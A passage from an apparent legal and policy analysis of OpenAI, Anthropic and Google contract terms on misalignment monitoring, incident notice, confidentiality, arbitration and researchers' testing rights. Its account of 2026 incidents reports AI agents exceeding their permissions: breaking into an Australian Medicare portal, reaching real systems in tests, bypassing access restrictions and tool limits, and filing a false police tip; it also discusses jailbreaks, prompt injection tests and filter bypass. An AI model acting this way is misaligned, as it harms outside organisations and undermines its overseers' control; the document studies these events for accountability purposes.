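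After a stop, OpenAI's developer documentation instructs customers to halt further actions, preserve the relevant records and show the error to the person responsible for the task. These instructions may be binding, because customers who connect their own software to the models are bound by the documentation. But customers only have to preserve records "according to your data handling policies", so a business whose policy is to store nothing could arguably comply by preserving nothing.

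OpenAI knows when its monitor raises an alert, but not necessarily whether the alert was correct. The customer finds that out by comparing the agent's actions with the intended task. The customer's finding would help OpenAI correct both the agent and the monitor, but OpenAI does not ask customers for it in the documentation.

Customers have only a weak claim to the monitoring. If OpenAI removed the monitor but still described it in the documentation, a customer could argue that OpenAI had broken its warranty that its services match their documentation. OpenAI could avoid this by rewriting the documentation page. The documentation also warns that the monitor can miss things, so a claim based on one missed email would be hard to make.

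### How far the two systems had been rolled out

OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider roll-out in September. By 23 November, OpenAI's documentation listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as available, subject to approval and technical requirements. The documentation does not show how many customers use it.

Anthropic's roll-out was less advanced. On 24 November, the company still described it as something that "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, described the roll-out as already under way for eligible customers, but applying did not guarantee access.

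In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. On AWS, the September announcement limited this to internal use until 31 December 2026, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement earlier. An insurer that built its own claims tool could qualify. A vendor that sells claims software to insurers would need separate terms with Anthropic to pass the exemption on to them.

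### Privacy against detection

The privacy objection is strongest where the law or professional duty limits who may see a document. Anthropic's customers gave privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. Their own staff already have the training and clearance to review such material. If Anthropic stored it too, the customers would also have to notify clients and change contracts. Help Net Security reported that they objected to the reviewer, not to review itself. Storing a second copy of a bank's confidential data also gives thieves another target.

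The case for keeping records is also strong, because a monitor that stores nothing between requests can't detect an attack spread over several days. But this doesn't show that the provider must hold the records, or that 30 days is the right period. Anthropic argued only that detection requires storage for "a meaningful period of time".

Customer-held records are a reasonable compromise when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials, but they work less well when the customer is the suspect. If a company's own security team were misusing the model, Anthropic's alerts could go to the people misusing it. OpenAI's limited signal offers some protection against this. The risk is probably small for a large, closely regulated bank, but it would grow if Anthropic opened the system to many more businesses.

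The compromise also leaves decisions about detection with the provider. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* observed that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards built into its models. Wells Fargo controls the logs under the September design, but Anthropic still runs the detection, and its announcement does not offer customers a say in what counts as a signal.

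### What the episode shows about bargaining power

Anthropic overrode negotiated promises for its new models by changing its standard terms, but it could not make customers buy those models. Older Claude models and competitors' products remained available with zero retention. For that reason, Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error". Less than three months after imposing the rule, Anthropic had announced a way around it.

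OpenAI's preview came 13 days before Anthropic's announcement and may have affected its timing. But Anthropic had probably started on the design earlier, since Help Net Security reported that members of a banking security group had worked on it with the company for months. Customers' refusal to use the models and the availability of alternatives both put pressure on Anthropic, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

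The episode also does not show that an ordinary customer could have obtained the same result. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A small vendor has to apply and may be refused. Anthropic reported that its large customers were concerned about monitoring, storage and review of their own data. It did not list a right to hear about faults the model had shown at other companies among their concerns.

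## Which incidents must be reported, and to whom

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard contract gives customers a right to be told about faults that a model has shown elsewhere. Both contracts do require notice of some matters, mostly security, personal data, lawsuits and changes to the service. Nearly all of these notices are between provider and customer. The main exception is that Anthropic's customers must warn their own users about accuracy.

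The OpenAI clause numbers below come from its May 2025 agreement and its current data processing addendum.

| Trigger | Who must tell whom | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised account | Customer tells provider | Promptly, once it believes this has happened (D.5) | Promptly, once it knows of unauthorised access (3.1) |
| Attack that floods or disrupts the service | Customer tells provider | Promptly (D.5) | No separate duty |
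| Personal data breach | Provider tells customer | Without undue delay and within 48 hours (addendum, G.1) | Without undue delay (addendum, 2.7) |
| Third-party claim | Party seeking an indemnity tells the party that owes it | Promptly (K.4) | Promptly, in writing (13.4) |
| Legal demand for confidential information | Party holding the information tells the other | Promptly, unless the law forbids it (E.3) | Reasonable efforts to tell beforehand (7.3) |
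| Suspension of service | Provider tells customer | Reasonable efforts (I.3.b) | Reasonable efforts, beforehand where possible (8.2) |
| Update that materially reduces functionality | Provider tells customer | No duty | By email, with no deadline (2.3) |
| Changed terms | Provider tells customer | 30 days ahead, except for legal changes (M.3) | 30 days ahead if OpenAI judges the change material, except for legal changes (16.13) |
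| New subcontractor handling personal data | Provider tells customer | Before it gets access (addendum, C.3) | No set deadline (addendum, 2.9) |

The strictest duty concerns personal data breaches. Anthropic must notify the customer in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of one. It must then provide details such as the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and its response. If the customer audits Anthropic because of the breach, Anthropic bears its own costs, which it could otherwise charge to the customer. OpenAI promises reasonable help but does not specify a number of hours. In both contracts, the duty to report begins only when the provider becomes aware of the breach.

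Both clauses closely follow the GDPR, which requires a company that processes personal data for a client to tell the client about breaches. There is no comparable tradition of reporting misbehaviour, which probably explains some of the difference in precision.

In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, the duty to report a claim applies only to a party that wants the other to defend it. An insurer that intends to settle with the motorist on its own does not have to tell the provider. OpenAI defines a claim as legal proceedings that a third party has filed, which excludes a letter of complaint from the motorist. Anthropic's "claim, suit, or proceeding" could well include a letter demanding money.

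If OpenAI notifies a customer of reduced functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must then give thirty days' notice. The customer also has five business days to terminate if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, but that period starts with the update itself. Section 5.1 does not require OpenAI to announce the update, so a customer could lose the right to terminate before learning that it had that right.

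Neither contract expressly requires either party to report misbehaviour that is not a security breach.

### Six events under the two contracts

Of six events that could happen to the vendor in the insurance example, only a stolen key and a leak from the provider's own systems clearly require notice.

An API key is the secret code that a vendor's software uses to identify itself to the provider. If a thief steals the key and runs up charges, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts require the vendor to tell the provider promptly. The contracts differ when the vendor only suspects a theft, for example because an engineer accidentally posted the key on a public website and removed it an hour later. Anthropic's clause requires a report if the vendor "believes" that someone has compromised the account, while OpenAI's arguably lets the vendor wait until it knows that someone has used the key. Neither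 clause requires the provider to tell the vendor about a theft that the provider notices first.

A provider must give notice when personal data leaks from its systems. If an intruder copies the motorist's medical details from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic has 48 hours to tell the vendor. The insurer and the motorist are not Anthropic's customers, so whether they are told depends on the vendor's contracts and the law. If the intruder copies the details from the vendor's servers instead, the vendor has no duty to tell Anthropic unless the intruder also got into the vendor's Claude account.

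If the model emails the details to the wrong address, the vendor has a weaker claim to be notified by Anthropic than by OpenAI, because Anthropic's definition covers only "a breach of Anthropic's security", while OpenAI's doesn't specify whose security must be breached.

An agent that deletes a customer's files triggers no clear duty either. A clerk might ask it to remove duplicate claims, and it might delete the originals. Both definitions of a data breach include the accidental destruction of personal data, but only when a security failure causes it, and this agent had permission to delete files. OpenAI's misalignment monitor might send the vendor an alert. The vendor could tell the provider what happened, but feedback is voluntary under both contracts.

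Now suppose that the agent, while looking up repair costs, gets past the login page of a garage's website. Neither the provider nor the customer has a contractual duty to tell the garage. If OpenAI has suspended or terminated the customer's access, section 11.3 lets it share information about prompts and outputs that broke its rules where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party, such as the garage. The rules prohibit uses that violate other people's rights, so a break-in could count as a violation even if the customer never asked for one. Without a suspension or termination, OpenAI would need another basis for sharing the customer's confidential content. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no similar permission. If the garage sues, the clause on claims may require the provider or the customer to notify the other, but the garage would already know about the break-in.

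A provider might also find that a released model deceives its users, for instance by falsely claiming to have checked a document. Neither contract requires the provider to warn customers. The closest provision is OpenAI's duty to announce reduced functionality, which could apply if OpenAI fixed the problem by removing a feature. Customers would then hear about the removal, but might not be told about the deception.

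Customers therefore depend on what providers choose to publish. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each release that describes the model's behaviour and risks. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months. Customers can learn a great deal from these documents, but the commercial terms don't entitle anyone to them.

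Finally, the vendor's engineer might find a wording that gets past a safety filter nearly every time. The vendor is authorised to use the service and nobody has attacked its account, so neither account clause applies. An engineer who reports the method may also be admitting to a breach, because OpenAI's customers must not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI invites people to report customised versions of ChatGPT that violate its policies, but this too is optional.

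### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which their models affected outsiders. The cases below happened during training, testing or internal use, so there was often no customer for a contract to protect.

The best-documented incident is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved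 both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later in their daily check. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

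*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI admitted that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers that day.

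OpenAI's standard contract would not have required the September email, even if Services Australia had been a customer. The addendum covers personal data that OpenAI handles for a customer, but these files were on the agency's own server. Under section 3.1, a customer must report unauthorised access to OpenAI's services, but OpenAI has no matching duty to report when its agent gains unauthorised access to a customer's systems.

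A contract would at least have given the parties an agreed address for notices. The protection is limited, because OpenAI's notice to a customer counts as given when OpenAI emails it to the customer's account address. Under that rule, OpenAI would have given notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, although nobody read the email until the following afternoon.

OpenAI has disclosed other incidents besides the Medicare breach. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The notice clauses in its customer agreement did not require it to publish any of them. The total is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave because it depends on what OpenAI looked for and found.

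Anthropic had similar trouble finding its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had notified all the affected parties by the time it published the fourth case on 9 September.

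In another case, the tester published first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October.

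Anthropic's report of 9 October covered four less serious kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching webpages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations in its report. The company described the real-world impact as minimal.

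One of the organisations was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's commercial terms did not require it to tell the police, who were not party to those terms, and the model was not working for a customer.

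| Incident | Date of event | Provider found it | Provider told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |
| Fourth security-test case (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

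A notice deadline would have shortened only part of these delays. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 48 hours, as Anthropic must notify its customers after a data breach, the agency would have heard by about 14 August instead of 10 September. But a deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach, or the roughly seven months before Anthropic found its fourth case.

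### Why providers keep the triggers narrow

Neither contract explains why its notice duties stop where they do, but the companies' handling of these incidents suggests some reasons.

One problem with reporting every flag is the number of false alarms. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. If Anthropic had been required to notify customers of every flag, it would have sent 2.3 million notices for each serious incident, and customers would soon have stopped reading them.

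This is a good argument against reporting every flag, but a weak one against reporting confirmed incidents. Anthropic's second stage removed the false alarms without involving anyone outside the company. False alarms would be harder to identify in customers' traffic, since a provider often can't tell whether the insurer wanted a particular email sent. A duty to report confirmed incidents could leave that judgement to the customer.

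Providers also have reason to fear being held liable for incidents they report. A letter admitting that a model deleted a customer's files would be useful evidence if the customer sued. Anthropic's addendum partly addresses this problem for data breaches by providing that notifying a customer is not an acknowledgement of "any fault or liability". The same wording would work for model misbehaviour, although a customer could still rely on the facts in the letter.

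Companies may also want to finish investigating before they report. OpenAI had aimed to give the Australian agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on a small news site. Anthropic, by contrast, used a quicker search in July to disclose the incidents sooner, and that search missed a case. Even so, the organisations concerned were probably better off with an incomplete report in July than a complete one in September.

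Publicity can also expose a weakness that others could exploit. Anthropic gave this as a reason for not naming the organisations in its October report, and said the organisations had asked not to be named. This risk justifies delaying publicity, but not keeping the incident from the website's owner. OpenAI's model had found a way to run instructions on a government server without a password. OpenAI knew this for at least four weeks before it told the agency, during which somebody else could have found the same weakness.

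### What a customer may say in public

An insurer that has had trouble with an AI agent might want to warn other insurers. Its contract with the provider affects how much it can tell them.

If the insurer contracts directly with Anthropic, prompts and outputs are the insurer's confidential information under clause E.1, so it can publish them if it respects the motorist's privacy. OpenAI's agreement is less explicit about whose confidential information they are, but the customer owns the output, so the result should be the same.

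The insurer has less freedom to disclose what it learns from the provider. If an Anthropic engineer explains in confidence why the model sent the email, the insurer can't publish the explanation. It may therefore be free to publish what went wrong but not why. Audit results are subject to similar limits. Under OpenAI's addendum, the results of a customer's inspection are OpenAI's confidential information, even though the customer pays for the inspection. Anthropic's customers may use audit results only to satisfy regulators' audit requirements or to check compliance with the addendum.

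Naming the provider may also breach the contract. Section 10 of OpenAI's agreement bars each side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. OpenAI could object to a warning that "our OpenAI agent emailed claimants" because it reveals that the insurer is a customer. The insurer could reply that it was describing a faulty product, not a business relationship. Leaving out the name would be safer but would make the warning much less useful to other insurers.

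Anthropic's publicity clause does not restrict customers in this way and leaves them free to criticise Claude. It lets Anthropic name them publicly unless they opt out, and requires them to consider in good faith any request for a quote about why they use Claude.

Both confidentiality clauses exclude information that is already public, that the recipient legitimately gets from someone else, or that the recipient develops independently. A fault that the insurer discovers itself should therefore fall outside the clauses. Both also allow disclosures that the law requires, but neither expressly allows a voluntary report to a regulator. An insurer that wants to include the provider's confidential explanation in a voluntary report should first check whether a law protects that disclosure.

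Government customers may have to disclose more. Carahsoft, which sells technology to public bodies, publishes a version of Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies. In it, Anthropic recognises that the Freedom of Information Act may require agencies to release some information.

Leaving the provider may not lift the restrictions. Anthropic's confidentiality clause expressly continues after the contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the sections that continue, and the list omits confidentiality and publicity. A former customer could argue that it was free to speak, but relying on that argument would be risky because the agreement also preserves obligations that had already accrued.

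Confidentiality also limits what providers can disclose about customers. If Anthropic found the unrequested email in one insurer's records, it could not simply publish the transcript to warn 499 others, but it could describe the fault in general terms. This may partly explain why the incidents above came from tests and internal use. Companies also have fuller records of their own tests than of customers' traffic, especially when customers have zero data retention.

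### How arbitration keeps disputes out of view

If the insurer and the provider disagree about a fault, the dispute will usually go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for an informal settlement. After that, a single arbitrator decides the case, in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco for everyone else. OpenAI's agreement allows 60 days, after which the dispute goes to National Arbitration and Mediation, a private service.

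Neither arbitration clause expressly forbids the parties from discussing the case. But arbitration doesn't normally produce the public filings and judgments that a lawsuit does, so an insurer could prove that a model has a serious fault without the provider's other customers hearing about it.

Both companies also rule out class actions, in which many claimants sue together. OpenAI's agreement partly makes up for this by letting one arbitrator hear up to 50 similar demands together, if 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file them within 90 days. Insurers with the same problem would have to find one another before they could use this provision.

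Some disputes can still reach a court. Anthropic's terms let either side seek equitable relief, such as an order to stop doing something. They also let a party ask a court to enter judgment on an arbitrator's award, which may put the result on the public record. OpenAI's terms make exceptions for individual small claims and for orders against abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property.

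Outsiders have not agreed to arbitrate, so the motorist can sue in open court, where evidence about the agent may become public. But the motorist first has to learn that an AI agent sent the email, and neither contract requires anyone to disclose that.

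## Whether customers and researchers may test models and report faults

Safety feedback is information about a model's faults that a customer or tester can pass to the provider, such as an insurer's explanation of why its claims software emailed a motorist. Under the standard contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI, nobody has to send this information, and the provider can ignore it. Some tests that would uncover such faults may also break the contract.

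### What the provider owes in return for feedback

Under clause A.3 of Anthropic's commercial terms, customers give feedback at their "sole discretion", and Anthropic may use it "at its own risk and without obligation to Customer". If the vendor of the claims software blames the wrong component and this leads Anthropic to make a bad change, the vendor should not be liable for the mistake. Even if the report is correct, Anthropic owes the vendor nothing and does not have to reply.

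Section 9.3 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows OpenAI to "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". Feedback includes any comment on the services, so the same terms apply to a feature request and a report that an agent deleted files. Under section 12.2, OpenAI does not guarantee "that defects will be corrected". The OpenAI agreement for US federal agencies includes both clauses, although procurement rules limit how OpenAI can use an agency's feedback in advertising.

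The most useful feedback is often the transcript, but the contracts are unclear about whether providers may use it. OpenAI may not use customers' prompts and outputs to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, and Anthropic may not train models on them, but both may use feedback. A transcript pasted into a fault report is arguably both feedback and customer content. The vendor can avoid a dispute by removing the motorist's details and stating what the provider may do with the rest.

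Neither contract requires the provider to investigate a report, fix the fault or warn other customers. A customer that wants an answer is better off starting a dispute. Under clause J.1 of Anthropic's terms, the party that receives a notice of dispute must respond "in a timely manner". OpenAI must try to settle disputes informally, and must attend a settlement conference if the customer requests one.

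The customer still needs grounds for a dispute, which are hard to find with Anthropic because it warrants so little. OpenAI gives customers more to rely on because it promises that its services will match their documentation. If a fault is a material breach of that promise, the customer can give written notice and may terminate if OpenAI doesn't fix the breach within thirty days. OpenAI can't rely on its disclaimer about defects in section 12.2 to avoid this, because the disclaimer is subject to the warranty.

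Google Cloud gives a firmer warranty on "Premium Software", which customers run on their own systems. For a year after delivery, Google must repair or replace software that materially departs from its documentation, or refund prepaid fees if repair isn't commercially reasonable. Customers lose the warranty if they don't report the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The warranty doesn't cover models that Google hosts, because Google's terms treat software and services separately.

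### Customers testing their own systems

Customers have to do some testing of the model, because they can hardly meet their duty to evaluate its outputs otherwise. Running 1,000 old claims through the software and comparing the results with the clerks' decisions should cause no difficulty under either contract.

Adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the system fail, are riskier. OpenAI's customers must not bypass protective measures or safety mitigations "for the Services". The vendor can try to defeat a filter it built itself, because that filter is not part of OpenAI's services. But OpenAI trains its models to resist hidden instructions. If the vendor writes a test claim with hidden instructions to approve it, and the model follows them, the vendor has arguably bypassed a safety mitigation.

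The duty to evaluate outputs supports a narrower reading, since a claims tool that claimants can manipulate is plainly unsuitable. Still, section 3.3 has no exception for testing. OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks it, and the customer also loses the contract's usual protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI would have to prove a loss, and a small test is unlikely to cause one, so suspension is the more realistic risk. That risk is lower for a federal agency's testers because, although the agency's agreement contains the same ban, OpenAI cannot suspend the agency for a breach alone.

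Anthropic's clause D.4 does not ban bypassing safeguards, but customers must also follow the separate usage policy, so a tester should check both. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". A vendor that tests a model by rewording a forbidden request hundreds of times will look much like the best-of-N attackers Anthropic monitors for.

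OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit reverse engineering. OpenAI defines it to include attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, while Anthropic doesn't define it. Asking a model the same question in many ways to learn when it fails should be acceptable, because the tester is describing the model's behaviour, not trying to reconstruct the model. Working out the exact rules of a hidden safety filter is more likely to count as reverse engineering. Anthropic also prohibits customers from supporting anyone else's attempt, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by hiring a security firm.

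### Benchmarks and preview products

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing systems. Under Section 7 of Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms, a customer may run benchmark tests "itself" but may not let a third party run them. An insurer that wants independent assurance therefore cannot hire an evaluator to benchmark Google's services. It could probably run tests that the evaluator designed, but the evaluator would have to trust the insurer to report the results honestly.

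The customer may publish its results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the tests and lets Google benchmark the customer's own public products and publish the results. Requiring the method makes sense for a speed test, where a company might otherwise choose flattering settings. In a safety test, it could force the customer to publish the exact prompts that make an agent misbehave before Google has fixed the fault.

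Google does not define "benchmark tests" in section 7, so a search for one particular fault may not count as one. If it doesn't, section 7 neither restricts nor permits it. Google Cloud recorded on 22 December 2025 that it had "clarified" customers' benchmark testing rights, but its summary does not explain what changed.

Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use some unfinished products only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose their output to a third party without Google's written permission. A customer who saw a preview agent misbehave would need that permission before showing the output to an outside expert. Google exempts Gemini 3.1 Pro, all paid preview products and many others from this restriction when customers use them through its Agent Platform.

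### Outside researchers

A university researcher who wants to test a model in the public interest has no deployment of their own to evaluate and may be using an ordinary consumer account. Google's (2026) general terms of service, effective 30 July, forbid jailbreaking, prompt injection and other adversarial prompts outside the company's own programmes for testing safety and finding bugs.

The ban has no exception for good motives. A researcher who tests outside Google's programmes breaks the terms even if they find a dangerous fault and report it the same day, and Google may close accounts for material or repeated breaches. Google's misuse detection could also flag the research before the researcher has anything to report.

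Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has no account to lose, although the licence may contain its own restrictions.

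Researchers who test models may also risk criminal charges. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't stop a provider from closing a researcher's account or suing.

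### Safe harbours and coordinated disclosure

Both Klyman et al. and the Stanford brief proposed a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish research that meets certain conditions. HackerOne advises organisations to state clearly that they authorise good-faith security research and will protect it from legal action. It adds that such a statement may help distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach under privacy laws. That could matter to a provider that must notify its customers of breaches.

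HackerOne (2026) published a version for AI in January. Organisations that adopt it agree to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- refrain from legal action against the researcher
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service
- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research

The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the claims-software vendor adopted it, a researcher could test the software without fear of action by the vendor, but the vendor could not give permission on behalf of Anthropic, whose model the software uses. A researcher who tested the whole product would need permission from both companies, and perhaps from the cloud company. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in its announcement, but did not name any organisation that had adopted the new safe harbour.

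Researchers usually report a security flaw privately and publish once the company has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's disclosure policy follows this approach. According to CyberScoop, researchers must not reveal a vulnerability without notice from Anthropic, but the company says it supports their right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing".

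The same policy limits researchers to the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That works well for a security flaw that one successful attempt can demonstrate. But if a model sends an unrequested email once in every 20,000 claims, a researcher would need to run about 60,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. The researcher could argue that 60,000 was the minimum for this fault, but getting Anthropic's agreement first would be safer.

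A report to one company may not reach others whose products have the same fault. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes researchers' calls for standard reporting formats and for ways to relay reports along the AI supply chain. Relaying reports would have helped the 500 insurers in the earlier example recognise that their unrequested emails came from a single fault.

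### What bug bounties accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025, choosing the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They collected 168 policies and analysed in detail the 48 that mentioned AI flaws. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while 36% had no public channel for reports. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel.

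The researchers also counted how often the policies put particular AI flaws in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Amazon excluded some others, saying they had "no clear application security impact". Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks might be infeasible. Five companies excluded flaws that testers could not reproduce reliably.

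These rules make sense for a security team with limited time, but they are poorly suited to model misbehaviour. The unrequested email involves no intruder, the model may not repeat it on demand, and the harm falls on the motorist, who is outside the user's session. Piao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared the policies with 320 real incidents. The policies concentrated on technical flaws, while most of the incidents concerned harmful content.

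About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour for people who report faults, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% of those that mentioned AI set a concrete timeline for responding. The customer contracts lack both, so a researcher may have a clearer promise of a reply than even a large customer.

OpenAI (2026) later went further than most of the policies in the study by launching a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its scope includes any potentially harmful action by an "agentic OpenAI product" if the report shows plausible and material harm, so misbehaviour can qualify even without an attacker.

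The main limitation is the restriction to OpenAI products. If ChatGPT's agent emailed medical details to a stranger, a report would have a good chance of being accepted. The vendor's claims software is not an OpenAI product, even if it runs on an OpenAI model. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case, but they must create a direct path to "user harm" and have a discrete fix. The motorist isn't a user, and the fault may have no known fix.

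Rare faults are also at a disadvantage. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection that hijacks an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. The top reward, $7,500, is for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently and that come with recommended fixes, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly. It would be hard to earn that reward for a fault that appears once in 20,000 claims, however much harm it did across all of OpenAI's customers.

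Jailbreaks are outside the public programme, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. This larger prize went to at most one winner for a single, probably very difficult, task, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cares more about misuse than misbehaviour.

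### Whether permission to test would shelter attackers

One objection to a general right to test is that attackers would claim to be researchers. A provider often cannot tell the two groups apart when a prompt arrives, and anyone it suspended could cite a broad exemption to argue for reinstatement.

HackerOne's safe harbour protects only good-faith research, and Anthropic's policy covers only people whose "sole purpose" is to find a vulnerability they can report. An attacker who exploited a weakness or stole data would not meet these conditions. But someone has to judge good faith afterwards, while an automated monitor may block the account immediately. An honest researcher could lose access halfway through a study and have to argue to get it back.

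Approving testers in advance avoids this problem, because the provider knows whose prompts to expect. OpenAI does this for its red team network, a group of outside experts it commissions to attack its models. It selects them through applications, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reported. This makes the testing less independent, because OpenAI decides who takes part and what they work on. The Stanford brief called for outside research so that companies would not "grade their own homework".

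The objection is much stronger for some tests than for others. Instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous whoever extracts them from a model, so providers have good reason to restrict who may test for them. An attacker would gain very little from a test of whether a claims agent sends emails that nobody requested, if it is run on invented claimants in a closed test account. Providers could allow every customer to run such tests while requiring approval for the dangerous ones. Prompt injection is a harder case, because a hidden instruction that works on the vendor's test system might work just as well on another company's live agent.

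## Who pays when the model causes harm

All five providers promise to defend customers against outsiders' claims only when those claims concern intellectual property. The provider may pay if a publisher sues an insurer because the model copied pages of a repair guide into the insurer's leaflet, but none of these indemnities applies if a motorist sues because the model emailed their medical details to a stranger.

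### Indemnities for infringement

Providers began making these promises in the autumn of 2023, when customers feared that copyright owners would sue them for using generative AI. Microsoft offered to defend users of its Copilot assistants, then extended the offer to the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Google Cloud followed on 12 October with two indemnities, which *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) explained to customers. One covers claims about the data Google used to train its models, and Google said its existing terms already included this protection. The other covers claims about what the models produce.

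Suggs and Venables also offered to keep discussing "other specific use cases that may need coverage". Google Cloud has since added image and video models to its list of covered services, but its promise about output still concerns infringement. Microsoft's current promise, the Customer Copyright Commitment, is in its *For Online Services*, quoted here in the June 2026 version.

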